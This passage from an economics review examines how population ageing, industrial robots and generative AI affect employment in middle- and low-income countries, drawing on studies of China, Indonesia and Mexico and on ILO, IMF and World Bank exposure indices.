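After controlling for income, internet access, region, and firm size and sector, Nguyen finds that having 10 more older people per 100 people of working age is associated with a rise in adoption of about 0.6 percentage points, almost a third of the average rate. The link is clearest in middle-income countries, statistically weaker in low-income ones, and not significant in advanced economies, nearly all of which have old populations. It is significant in manufacturing but not in services, and strongest in firms with at least 100 workers.

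Nguyen also finds that manufacturers and service firms in older countries are more likely to develop products that contain AI or automation. If these products spread as robots have, young countries will be able to buy software designed for customers who are short of staff.

Other results in the paper weaken the inference that young countries will adopt less automation. Neither the birth rate nor the growth of the working-age population predicts adoption in the way we would expect if labour scarcity drove it. Firms seem to respond to the number of older people already in the population, and a rapid inflow of young workers has no measurable effect of its own. When Nguyen weights the sample to represent each country's formal firms, the link with ageing shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. This weighting gives more influence to small firms, few of which automate whatever the age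 of the population.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found a different pattern for AI adoption across 24 industries in 15 European Union countries between 2021 and 2025. Adoption was highest where the share of workers aged 25 to 49 was highest, and lower where more of the workforce was under 25 or over 50. This pattern was much weaker in industries highly exposed to AI, which include much office work.

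Age can affect adoption in opposite ways, which may explain why the results differ. A shortage of workers gives a firm a reason to automate, but the firm also needs staff who are able and willing to use the new system. Cette and colleagues suggest that prime-age employees have more experience and less fear of losing their tasks. A few engineers can install a welding robot, but a writing assistant helps little unless office staff choose to use it. Most European countries already have old populations, so adoption there may depend more on differences in staff than on differences in labour shortages.

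### Does the argument apply to office work?

The results for robots do not apply well to office work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, ageing makes support workers more plentiful and lowers their wage, so firms have less reason to automate support tasks. They found no effect of ageing on computer imports, and noted in 2021 that economists had done little research on automating work outside production.

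The model's assumption about age also fits young countries badly. Older workers may do much of the support work in Germany, but in Cairo or Tunis many applicants for office jobs are recent graduates. Schooling can make production workers scarce even where young people are plentiful, because educated workers are less likely to take blue-collar jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robot adoption rose with schooling in OECD countries, though the link was not significant in the full sample. A country with many graduates might therefore have too many office workers and too few welders.

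AI may also compete with younger workers than robots did. Robots mainly replaced middle-aged production workers in the United States. André and Schief (2026), in *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, estimated from the OECD's survey of adult skills that exposure to automation by AI falls quickly with age, because experience tends to complement AI. If the scarcity argument applied to offices, firms would have the strongest reason to adopt AI where junior staff are hard to find, as in an ageing country with few new graduates. Egyptian firms would have less reason, because junior staff there are easy to find and cheap.

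The direct evidence for this is thin. When Nguyen counts only firms that explicitly mention AI or machine learning, ageing still raises adoption, but the result is only marginally significant and rests on 221 firms. These firms are more often in services than in manufacturing, so the measure reflects office work better than the robot data do.

Even if the effect is real, an abundance of young workers protects office jobs only while those workers cost less than software. Once software is cheaper, a young country has more jobs at risk, because a larger share of its workforce is at the age when AI can most easily take over their tasks. The losses would appear first in entry-level hiring.

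Young workers may nevertheless find it easier to change occupation. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust. Aging and the Speed of Automation Adoption*, models a government that chooses how fast an economy should automate, and finds that the best speed is higher when displaced workers are younger. The calculations use conditions typical of rich OECD countries. A displaced 24-year-old clerk in Tunis or Baghdad has many years to learn another trade, but benefits only if employers in that trade are hiring.

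## Industrial robots in middle-income countries

In most countries that industrialised, factories hired large numbers of young people who had left farming with little schooling. Robots can change factory employment in a middle-income country in two ways. Local firms may buy robots, which has both a displacement effect and a productivity effect there. Firms in richer trading partners may also buy robots and do at home the work they used to send abroad, so a worker in Mexico can lose a job because a factory in Ohio installed robots.

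### Where firms install robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, compiles figures from robot suppliers. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
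|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% |
| Brazil | almost 4,300 | +38% |

China accounted for 59 per cent of industrial robots installed worldwide. India, Mexico and Brazil together installed about 20,000, or roughly 3 per cent. Even China has only 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, according to The Robot Report.

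A few industries buy most industrial robots. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took about 72 per cent of China's new robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). In Brazil, carmakers bought almost half, and the IFR thinks investment by Chinese car companies was the likely reason for the jump. In countries with few robots, new ones often arrive with a new foreign factory, which makes it hard to separate the robots' effect on employment from the factory's.

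### Robots bought at home: China and Indonesia

Few surveys record which firms use robots. Economists therefore estimate how exposed each city or district is, from the industries it had before robots spread:

E_c = Σ_s ℓ_cs × (R_s / L_s)

Here ℓ_cs is the share of city c's workers in industry s, R_s is the number of robots the industry uses nationally, and L_s is the number of people it employs. If the car industry has 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry has any, a city with 10% of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and a city with 1% has an exposure of 0.2. Researchers compare how employment changed in the two cities.

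Firms may buy robots because business is booming, which would make robots seem to increase employment. Researchers therefore predict each industry's robot use from the same industry's robot use in other countries, which reflects better and cheaper robots more than local conditions. Comparing two cities would still miss any gain from robots making goods cheaper nationwide, because both cities would benefit.

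Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, applied this method to a household survey that followed 7,098 Chinese non-farm wage workers from 2010 to 2016. When a city's exposure rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread across cities and years), its workers became 5.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, compared with an average employment rate of 81 per cent. Those who stayed in work earned about 8 per cent less an hour and worked about 8 per cent more hours, so their annual earnings did not clearly change.

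The job losses fell mainly on people with little schooling. Employment dropped by 7.2 percentage points among those who had finished middle school at most, and did not change significantly among those with at least three years of college. It dropped by 6.9 points among workers aged 45 to 59 and by 3.7 points among those aged 16 to 24, whose hourly pay did not clearly fall. The same rise in exposure added 4.2 points to the share of young workers taking technical courses, which had averaged only 3.4 per cent. Older workers took no more courses, and more of them retired early. A young workforce may therefore adjust to robots more easily than an old one, although young Chinese workers still lost jobs.

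*How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that household borrowing rose by 10 per cent as families kept their consumption steady. *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023) links exposure to robots in China to less illness and injury among manufacturing workers, but also to worse mental health, especially among older and less educated workers.

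The employment results hold up when Giuntella and colleagues control for trade and foreign investment, and when they exclude the electronics or car industry. Their pay data are weaker because they end in 2014 and are self-reported. Six years may also be too short for productivity gains to create new jobs.

Calì and Presidente (2021), in *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country*, found the opposite in Indonesia, where annual robot purchases rose from about 350 in 2009 to almost 3,000 in 2015. They compared 276 regencies (districts averaging about 800,000 people) between 2008 and 2015. Where exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation more than average, manufacturing employment grew by about 6 per cent more, services employment by about 3 per cent more and average wages by about 5 per cent more. Employment in farming and mining fell by almost 10 per cent, which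 suggests that workers moved from these sectors to manufacturing and services. The effect on total employment was positive but not statistically significant.

Calì and Presidente also studied individual factories. Their data did not show which factories had robots, so they assumed that in industries that imported robots, the most exposed factories were those with many secondary-school leavers, who do most of the routine work in Indonesia. These factories cut their costs, exported a larger share of their output and bought more from Indonesian suppliers. They employed fewer production workers and more staff in other roles. The effect on total employment was slightly negative, but it became positive when they included extra orders from customers that automated.

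In a 2022 revision of the study, Calì and Presidente report clearer gains. One more robot per thousand workers raised a plant's productivity by 7 per cent and its employment by 1 per cent. The revised figure for whole regencies is much larger. Manufacturing employment there grew 31 percentage points more over seven years for each extra robot per thousand workers.

Robots alone are unlikely to have had such a large effect. The figure implies about 300 new jobs per robot if the thousand are factory workers, and a few dozen if they are workers of all kinds. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot removed about six jobs. More likely, the robots came with new car and tyre plants that would have hired many people anyway. Calì and Presidente control for world demand for each industry's products, but this does not capture a foreign carmaker's decision to build in a particular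 regency. Their finding that robots increased employment is more credible than their estimate of how much.

The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025), on East Asia and the Pacific, also reports that new technologies raised employment overall, because gains in productivity and scale outweighed displacement. The gains went mainly to skilled workers. Some less skilled workers in routine and manual jobs ended up in informal work, a loss that would not show up in a simple count of jobs.

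### Why the results differ

Calì and Presidente think the main reason is that Indonesia was at an earlier stage of automation. Firms first automate the tasks where machines have the greatest advantage over people, so early robots save more than later ones. Displaced workers also crowd into fewer remaining tasks, which lowers what each worker adds to output. In Indonesia, job gains were smallest in the plants already most exposed to robots. Across 61 countries and 12 industries between 2007 and 2015, robots were associated with falling manufacturing employment in the rich OECD economies and rising employment elsewhere.

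This explanation fits Germany better than China. In 2011 Indonesia had 0.018 robots per thousand workers and China had 0.1, which is tiny by German standards. If the stage of adoption alone explained the results, the gains would have had to run out very quickly.

It also seems to clash with the wage rule, under which a robot saves little where wages are low. Both can be true if the first robots do tasks that local workers do badly. Calì and Presidente point out that Indonesian 15-year-olds scored 371 in the OECD's reading tests, against an OECD average of 487. A robot that welds or assembles precisely may let a factory meet foreign customers' standards, which its low-paid workers could not meet by hand.

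Exports matter for the same reason that demand mattered in the example of the hundred clerks. A small exporter can sell far more without pushing down the world price, so its productivity effect can be larger. China was already the world's largest exporter of manufactured goods, so its factories may have had less room to expand sales. Neither study tests this directly.

The two studies also measure different things. Giuntella and colleagues followed individual people, most of whom already had jobs, whereas Calì and Presidente counted the jobs in a place. A city can gain jobs while its older machine operators lose theirs, if the new jobs go to newcomers with more schooling. This difference can't account for the whole gap, because the Chinese results barely change when Giuntella and colleagues include farm workers and other age groups.

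The evidence on who gains and who loses is similar in both countries. In Indonesia, too, production workers gained least from robots, the pay gap between more and less educated workers widened, and labour's share of value added fell in the exposed plants.

### Robots bought by trading partners

Firms in rich countries offshore work to save on wages, and reshore it when they bring it back. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, studied how robots in the United States affected jobs in Mexico. Mexico's export factories, or maquiladoras, assemble American parts, work that robots can also do, and ship the finished goods back. Their share of Mexican manufacturing employment rose from 4 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 2002.

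A US firm that automates this work has good reasons to do so at home. Fitting a robot into a production line costs an additional 40 to 150 per cent of the robot's price, and the specialists who do this are easier to find in the United States. Producing there also saves on transport.

Faber used the exposure formula with two changes. He counted robots in American factories, weighted by how much each American industry relied on Mexican imports in the early 1990s. He then spread them across Mexico according to where each industry's export workers lived in 1990. In an area with average exposure, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less between 1990 and 2015 than it would have without American robots. Nationally, this comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs. Men lost more jobs than women, and machine operators with little schooling lost the most.

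Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, which supports the view that the effect came through trade. The loss may include factories that American firms never built in Mexico as well as production they moved back to the United States. Chinese competition in the American market grew over the same years and hit many of the same industries, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well Faber's method separates the effect of robots from that of Chinese competition.

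Studies of other Latin American countries found similar effects. Kugler and co-authors (2020), as summarised by Calì and Presidente, found that American robots reduced Colombia's exports to the United States. According to Faber, Stemmler (2019) found that foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment in Brazil by cutting its exports of finished goods.

Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) reached a more hopeful result by comparing trade across many countries and industries. According to Faber, they found that when rich countries adopted more robots, their imports from developing countries rose on average, and their exports rose even more.

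Robots in a carmaker's own plant could help or hurt its suppliers in Mexico. Suppose the carmaker makes 1,000 cars a year and buys $2,000 of Mexican parts for each, or $2 million a year. If the robots lower the price of the car and sales rise to 1,200, it buys $2.4 million of Mexican parts, and its suppliers hire. But if the robots also take over $500 of work per car that Mexicans used to do, the carmaker buys only $1,500 of parts for each of its 1,200 cars, or $1.8 million, and the suppliers lose business. Sales would have to rise by a third to make up for the lost work.

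The rich-country imports that Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers measured can therefore rise while some workers in poorer countries lose their jobs. Country totals combine parts makers, who gain, with assemblers, who lose, and Stemmler's result for Brazil concerns finished goods, which assemblers make. Rich countries' exports rose by more than their imports, so factories in poorer countries may also have lost sales at home.

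When Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers looked at the United States alone, they found that its robots did not raise imports from developing countries. Mexico and Colombia both depend heavily on American customers, so this finding further reduces the conflict with the Latin American studies.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, found that American robots reduced Mexican exports to the United States, and reduced factory employment in areas that specialised in tasks robots could do. Employment rose in other areas, so Mexico as a whole had no clear loss. Faber's total is more negative partly because he defined exposed areas by their industries in 1990, before robots had spread, while Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler used data from 2000 and 2004. Robots in Mexico's own factories also hurt local labour markets, which is closer to the result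 for China than the one for Indonesia.

In 2025, robot installations rose in the United States and fell in Mexico for the third year running. This would fit a shift in production from Mexico to the United States, but tariffs could also explain it. The IFR expects trade policy and supply chain worries to bring more factories to high-wage countries, and those factories to buy robots because labour there is scarce or expensive. In such cases, government policy brings production back and robots make it affordable to produce there.

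### Does cheap labour lose its value?

The studies so far measure what robots have already done. Several economists fear a larger loss, in which labour-saving technology closes off the route that East Asia took out of poverty. Dani Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) showed that recent developing countries have reached their peak share of factory employment at lower incomes than earlier industrialisers did. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warned that AI and automation could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from world trade. The argument has four premises:

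1. Poor countries have caught up mainly by exporting manufactured goods that take a lot of labour to make.
2. They won those markets because low wages outweighed their disadvantages, such as expensive credit, unreliable power and distance from customers.
3. Robots reduce the labour that each product needs, so low wages save less.
4. No other sector can employ as many people with little schooling and keep raising their productivity.

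If all four hold, poor countries will lose their factories, or never get them, before they become rich.

A hypothetical example illustrates the third step. A jacket costs $20 to make in a rich country, half of it for labour. In a poor country labour costs only $2, but freight, credit and power raise the other costs to $14, so the total is $16 and the poor country wins the order. Robots then cut the rich country's total to $14, including the cost of the machines. With its old method, the poor country could match that price only if its workers were unpaid.

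Korinek and Stiglitz add that a poor country can lose even if its own factories never automate, because its exports become cheaper relative to its imports. A government can in principle tax the winners from automation within its borders to compensate the losers, but no government taxes American robot owners to compensate Bangladeshi garment workers.

East Asia's experience strongly supports the premise about exports. In the World Bank's *East Asia and Pacific bolder reforms key to generating jobs* (2025), Aaditya Mattoo, the bank's chief economist for the region, credits labour-intensive export growth with lifting a billion people out of poverty in three decades. He names trade protection and job automation as the two threats to that growth.

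The claim that robots are already eroding the advantage of low wages is weaker. The World Bank's *How new technologies are reshaping work in East Asia and Pacific* (2025) observes that new technologies are often profitable only in higher-wage sectors and wealthier economies. Much labour-intensive work remains hard to automate, and Indonesia's textile industry adopted no robots between 2008 and 2015. Adidas tried to bring shoemaking back to Germany and the United States with two highly automated "Speedfactories", which employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical Asian shoe factory. It closed both by 2020 and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia.

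Firms in poor countries can also buy robots and export more, as Indonesian firms did. Buying robots is more likely to protect a country's factories than its jobs. The capital-intensive plants of Ethiopia and Tanzania show that a country can stay competitive in world markets while its factories employ few people.

Robots cannot explain most of the early deindustrialisation that Rodrik documented, because much of it happened when developing countries and their customers had few robots. He found that trade played a large part and that Asian exporters of manufactured goods largely escaped the trend. Faber estimates that robots lowered Mexico's employment rate by less than half a percentage point over 25 years, which is a real loss but far too small to end manufacturing as a path to development.

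A greater danger may come from China. As wages rose in Japan, then in South Korea and Taiwan, and later in China, labour-intensive industries moved to poorer countries. Robots could let China keep those industries despite its higher wages and shrinking workforce. Its electronics factories alone installed 96,400 robots in 2025, about nine times as many as all of India's industries, and the IFR forecasts that the Chinese robot market will grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029. The studies of Latin America cover robots in the countries that buy its goods, so they would not capture the loss to countries such as Bangladesh or Egypt when factories stay in Guangdong.

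Chinese robot makers might also help poorer countries. They supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2025, and if competition leads them to sell cheap machines abroad, more factories elsewhere could afford to automate. Those factories might then survive, with fewer workers per unit of output.

The least settled part of the argument is whether other sectors could replace factories. Exported office services are the usual candidate, but AI threatens them too.

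### Factories in Turkey and North Africa

In Turkey, large manufacturers are far more likely than small ones to import robots. Robots could therefore eliminate jobs in the larger plants while affecting most firms only through competition.

Morocco, Tunisia and Egypt have no local studies like those of Mexico or Indonesia, so we can only infer the effects of robots from their industries. Morocco assembles cars for export, and car plants everywhere use robots for welding and painting. Such a plant may still add jobs when it opens, as in Indonesia, because the country had no car workers for the robots to displace. Tunisia and Morocco make wiring for European cars, and all three countries make clothes. Cables and cloth change shape when a machine grips them, which is one reason people still do this work by hand.

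Europe buys most of what Tunisian and Moroccan factories export, so European robots matter to them as American robots matter to Mexico. So far, Europe shows little sign of a rush to automate. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that robot installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent in 2025, and the IFR reports falls of 8 per cent in France, 11 per cent in Italy and 15 per cent in Spain. These figures count only new machines, so the total number in use may still have grown.

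That could change as robots improve. The IFR expects advances in AI, machine vision and sensing to let robots do new tasks, and simpler programming to make them cheaper to install. A robot that could reliably thread and clip soft cables would put Tunisian wiring plants at risk, because European carmakers buy from them in large part because of their low wages.

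## How many jobs generative AI could take over or assist

Generative AI can be used in offices, shops and schools, where robots are of little use. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so rather than wait for years of employment data, economists estimate how exposed different jobs are to generative AI. Their estimates of the share of workers in developing countries with exposed jobs range from about a tenth to two-fifths, depending on the country group. Much of this variation comes from how researchers build their exposure indices.

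### From task lists to a share of jobs

The ILO and NASK, Poland's national research institute, published an index for worldwide use in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). They started with the Polish government's classification of occupations, which lists nearly 30,000 tasks. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), 1,640 workers judged how far AI could automate a representative sample of 2,861 of these tasks, and experts reviewed their answers. The researchers trained a model on the corrected answers and used it to score other tasks from 0 to 1, including the 3,123 tasks that the ILO's international classification lists for 436 occupations.

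A job's score is the mean of its task scores. The researchers also calculate the standard deviation, which shows how much those scores vary. The two jobs below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Job | Scores of four tasks | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Shop assistant | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Generative AI could do most of a clerk's work. It could also answer customers' questions for a shop assistant, but it could not fill the shelves. The ILO sorts exposed jobs into four gradients, from low average exposure that varies widely between tasks (Gradient 1) to high average exposure that is similar across tasks (Gradient 4). Economists usually treat Gradients 3 and 4 as at risk of automation and Gradients 1 and 2 as suited to augmentation.

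This division assumes that workers with varied tasks will keep their jobs, although a tool that saves them time can reduce hiring, as in the example of the hundred clerks. Some American evidence still supports the division. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) cite a study by Hampole and co-authors in *Disruption without Dividend?*, the joint ILO and World Bank paper that Digital Watch summarised. In that study, demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks rose, but increased as exposure varied more between tasks.

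The last step is to count workers. If a labour force survey finds 3 per cent of a country's workers in jobs like the clerk's and 10 per cent in jobs like the shop assistant's, the country has 3 per cent of jobs at risk of automation and 10 per cent that AI could assist. Each job counts as a whole, even though AI could do only some of its tasks. Where surveys record only broad occupations, Gmyrek and colleagues use detailed averages from a country with similar income, internet use and types of work. Their study covers 135 countries with two-thirds of the world's workers, but not China.

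### Adjusting for responsibility and training

IMF researchers separate assistance from replacement differently. They start from an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who linked ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities. These come from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation requires. A job scores highly if it depends on abilities closely linked to these uses of AI.

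*The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) rescales this index to run from 0 to 100. Dancers score 0, weaving machine operators about 25, bus drivers about 50, medical records technicians about 75 and financial managers 100. The index covers many kinds of AI, which is one reason bus drivers score higher than we might expect if it covered only text generators.

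A high score on this index could mean that AI helps the worker or that it replaces her. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, therefore add a measure of complementarity, θ (theta), which reflects how likely an exposed job is to keep its worker. They build it from O*NET data on the setting of the work, such as how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, and on the training it requires. People are unlikely to let AI diagnose diseases or fly aircraft without supervision, and workers with long training may find it easier to learn to use AI. The adjusted exposure is

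C-AIOE = AIOE × [1 − (θ − θ_min)]

Here AIOE is the original exposure score and θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. The job with the lowest complementarity, and so the least protection, keeps its full score. Every other job's score falls in proportion to how far its complementarity exceeds θ_min. The original score must be positive, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it.

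Judges are the IMF's example of a highly exposed but protected occupation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge has an exposure score (AIOE) of 80 and a complementarity score (θ) of 0.75, and that θ_min is 0.30. The judge's adjusted exposure is 80 × (1 − 0.45), or 44. A clerk with the same AIOE but a θ of 0.40 scores 80 × (1 − 0.10), or 72. Pizzinelli and colleagues found the same pattern. Many professionals and managers combine high exposure with high complementarity, while clerical workers have the highest adjusted scores.

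Pizzinelli and colleagues chose which features of a job count as protection, and they expect that protection to weaken if AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. If complementarity counted for half as much in the adjustment, the judge's score would rise from 44 to 62.

Pizzinelli and colleagues applied both versions to the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. The richer countries were more exposed because they have more professionals and managers, but including complementarity narrowed the gap. Highly exposed jobs with high complementarity went mainly to high earners, while those with low complementarity were spread evenly across the pay scale. Women were more exposed than men everywhere except India, where many women work in farming.

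### Worldwide estimates

The World Bank's flagship report for 2026 uses the ILO index. The World Bank gives these shares of existing jobs:

| Effect of generative AI | Low- and middle-income countries (%) | High-income countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Jobs that could gain in productivity | 16.2 | 18.7 |
| Remaining jobs | 79.3 | 67.1 |

In developing countries, AI could assist 3.6 jobs for every job it could automate, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. The ratio is higher almost entirely because AI could automate a smaller share of jobs in developing countries, which have few clerks but many shopkeepers and drivers.

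Other estimates are much higher or lower. The ILO estimates that one worker in four worldwide has a job with some exposure, and that 3.3 per cent of jobs are in the highest gradient. The IMF (2024) puts about 40 per cent of the world's workers, and 60 per cent of those in advanced economies, in high-exposure jobs. Demombynes and colleagues report the IMF's figure for low-income countries as 26 per cent, while their own is 12 per cent. Both estimates use the Felten index, so much of the gap probably comes from different thresholds for "high" exposure. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

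Exposure to generative AI differs less across countries among educated workers than among all workers. Gmyrek and colleagues find that 32.5 per cent of college graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 per cent in high-income countries. Poor countries have low national averages mostly because they have few graduates and office workers.

Younger workers are more likely to have automatable jobs. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 per cent of workers aged 16 to 35 have such jobs, compared with 4.3 per cent of those aged 56 to 65. Women there are also more exposed than men, at 10 per cent compared with 6 per cent. The age pattern remains when Gmyrek and colleagues compare workers of the same sex, schooling and industry. People aged 26 to 35 are the most likely to have an automatable job. This fits the argument that a young population has more jobs at risk when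 software becomes cheaper than junior staff.

### Who is already online

AI can assist only workers who have access to it, so Gmyrek and colleagues added data on internet access for 49 countries with 43 per cent of the world's workers. Where surveys did not record access, they used a model to predict it from characteristics such as age, schooling and occupation. The model was right for 83 per cent of people in the countries where they could check it.

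In low-income countries, few people have automatable jobs, but most of the people in those jobs have internet access. Among college graduates in these countries, 13.2 per cent have automatable jobs, and 72 per cent of that group have internet access. They are mostly clerks and professionals, whose work is often already done on computers, so an employer can hand it to AI without digitising it first.

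AI could assist workers such as shop assistants and drivers, but far fewer of them are online in the poorest countries. Shop assistants make up 6.7 per cent of workers in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with only 4.3 per cent of those in Guinea-Bissau. In Mali, 12 per cent of workers have exposed jobs and only a tenth of them are online, so only 1.2 per cent of the workforce could use AI in an exposed job.

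Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI before they see its benefits. The evidence for this is strongest in the poorest countries. Across the whole sample, AI could assist 441.8 million jobs, and the workers in 66.9 million of them (15 per cent) have no internet access. The true share is probably higher, because data are missing for many low-income countries. Even so, in most middle-income countries a lack of internet access cannot be the main reason workers do not benefit.

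The access data are also an imperfect guide to work because they describe internet access at home or personal use of devices. A clerk with no connection at home may use her employer's all day. Her own connection also does not determine whether she can be replaced, because her employer would run the software.

Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which poor countries never develop the large clerical workforce that rich countries once had. This is a concern because clerical jobs are often among the better ones. The idea resembles Rodrik's premature deindustrialisation, applied to office work. It is still a projection, since no country has yet gone through it.

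### Exposure and actual use

Rich and poor countries differ much more in their use of generative AI than in their exposure to it. The table shows the share of internet users who used ChatGPT in April 2025 (World Bank) and the share of jobs with some exposure to generative AI (ILO).

| Country group | Internet users who use ChatGPT (%) | Jobs with some exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | almost 25 | 34 |
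| Upper-middle-income | 5.8 | 25 |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7 | 20 |
| Low-income | 0.7 | 11 |

An internet user in a high-income country is about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while jobs' exposure to generative AI is only about three times as high. The usage figures come from website traffic, which probably overstates use in rich countries, where one person may connect from several devices. They also miss most AI use in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure. Neither problem is likely to explain a 36-fold gap.

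The gap in chatbot use between developing countries and the United States is smaller among firms. In the six developing countries the World Bank surveyed, firms were more than half as likely as American firms to use chatbots.

| Firms using the technology in 2026 (%) | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 17 | 24 |
| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 27 | 51 |
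| Agents or process automation, 5–19 workers | 8 | 14 |
| Agents or process automation, 20 or more workers | 14 | 42 |

Larger American firms are three times as likely as their counterparts to use agents or process automation, the forms of AI closest to replacing a worker at a task. This fits the wage rule, because an agent saves less money where clerks' wages are low. But wages cannot fully explain differences in AI use. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria use AI about as often as American firms, while firms in the richer countries of Mexico and Thailand use it less often. The survey also found that firms with better management, more innovation and higher productivity were more likely to adopt AI.

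The six-country average gives each country equal weight. Only 358 firms answered in Jordan and 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, so differences of a few percentage points between these countries mean little.

Few of the firms surveyed expected AI to reduce their own staff. On average, firms in both groups expected it to raise their employment by 6 or 7 per cent within three years. These forecasts leave out jobs lost at competitors, so total employment in the industry could fall even if firms that gain customers from rivals hire more people.

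The bank's economists project that, at current rates of use and with today's mix of jobs, AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. They attribute about two-thirds of the gap to wider adoption in rich countries. On these figures, slow adoption reduces developing countries' productivity gains more than their lower exposure to AI does, although it also delays the loss of clerical jobs.

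### Do the task lists fit poorer countries?

The Polish and American lists both describe work in richer countries, so Demombynes and colleagues expect them to overstate exposure in poorer ones. They reduced the problem by using detailed occupation codes, but the tasks attached to those codes are still American.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers’ Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, measured exposure to AI using surveys from 53 countries that ask workers about their tasks, such as how often they use email, read manuals or solve complex problems. Using American data, they estimated how the answers to 18 such questions relate to the abilities in the Felten index. They then applied the same relationship to workers elsewhere, so two secretaries with different tasks could receive different scores. For the United States, the results closely match the original index, with a correlation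 of 0.91 across occupations. They predicted scores for 55 more countries from those countries' economic characteristics, for a total of 108 countries with 89 per cent of the world's workers.

Differences in tasks within occupations account for about 78 per cent of the variation in exposure between countries. Differences in the mix of occupations, the usual explanation for poor countries' lower exposure, account for only 22 per cent. Workers in low-income countries score about 0.8 standard deviations lower on exposure than those in high-income countries, measured by the spread among American workers. The gap between rich and poor countries is widest for managers, professionals and technicians, whom the standard indices score the same everywhere.

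Gmyrek and colleagues made a similar correction for 46 countries and reached a similar conclusion. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Their evidence on tasks in poorer countries is less direct. Many workers there did not answer the survey's questions about reading, so Gmyrek and colleagues predicted how much analytical work people did from their computer use. A clerk who does complex calculations on paper would appear to do little analysis. Earlier tests found that the predictions agreed well with the answers people did give. Lewandowski and colleagues, who used a wider set of survey answers, support the general finding.

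Both corrections describe work as it was before ChatGPT. The surveys of poorer countries mostly date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only towns and cities. Lewandowski and colleagues find that computer and internet use explains 24 to 45 per cent of the variation in exposure, and that exposure rose in high-income countries after the early 2010s because tasks within occupations changed. As offices in Accra or Cairo digitise their records, their clerks will become easier for AI to assist and to replace, so the clerks' exposure may not stay low over the next decade.

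Task scores also depend on judgement. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested this for Britain by having nine AI models score the same tasks. All nine ranked workers in the two most skilled groups of occupations at least 31 percentile points higher for exposure than those in the two least skilled. But the two most skilled groups differed by only about four points, and two of the nine models reversed their order. We can therefore trust the finding that office and professional work is more exposed than manual work, but not small differences between similar occupations.

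Raters must also decide how much credit to give tasks that AI can perform only when a firm connects it to other software. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found that this decision makes the largest difference to who counts as exposed. It matters particularly in developing countries, where fewer firms have the systems to connect. Counting these tasks in full measures what AI could do in a well-equipped office, while leaving them out comes closer to what a small firm could do with a chatbot today.

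Most exposure indices rank occupations in roughly the same order. The World Bank compared six of them and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. This agreement is some evidence that the scoring is sound, but none of the indices corrects for differences in tasks between countries, so they could all overstate exposure in the same places.

### Scenarios for 2035

The World Bank also models what would happen if AI became able to do more. It ranks occupations by their current exposure and assumes that a fixed percentage of those not yet exposed become exposed each year, starting with the next in the ranking.

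| Scenario | Assumption | Exposed jobs in low- and middle-income countries, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | 2.5% of the remaining occupations a year | 25% |
| Moderate progress and more office work | The same, with the mix of jobs moving towards that of rich countries | just over 30% |
| Advanced progress | 10% of the remaining occupations a year, including manual work | over 50% |

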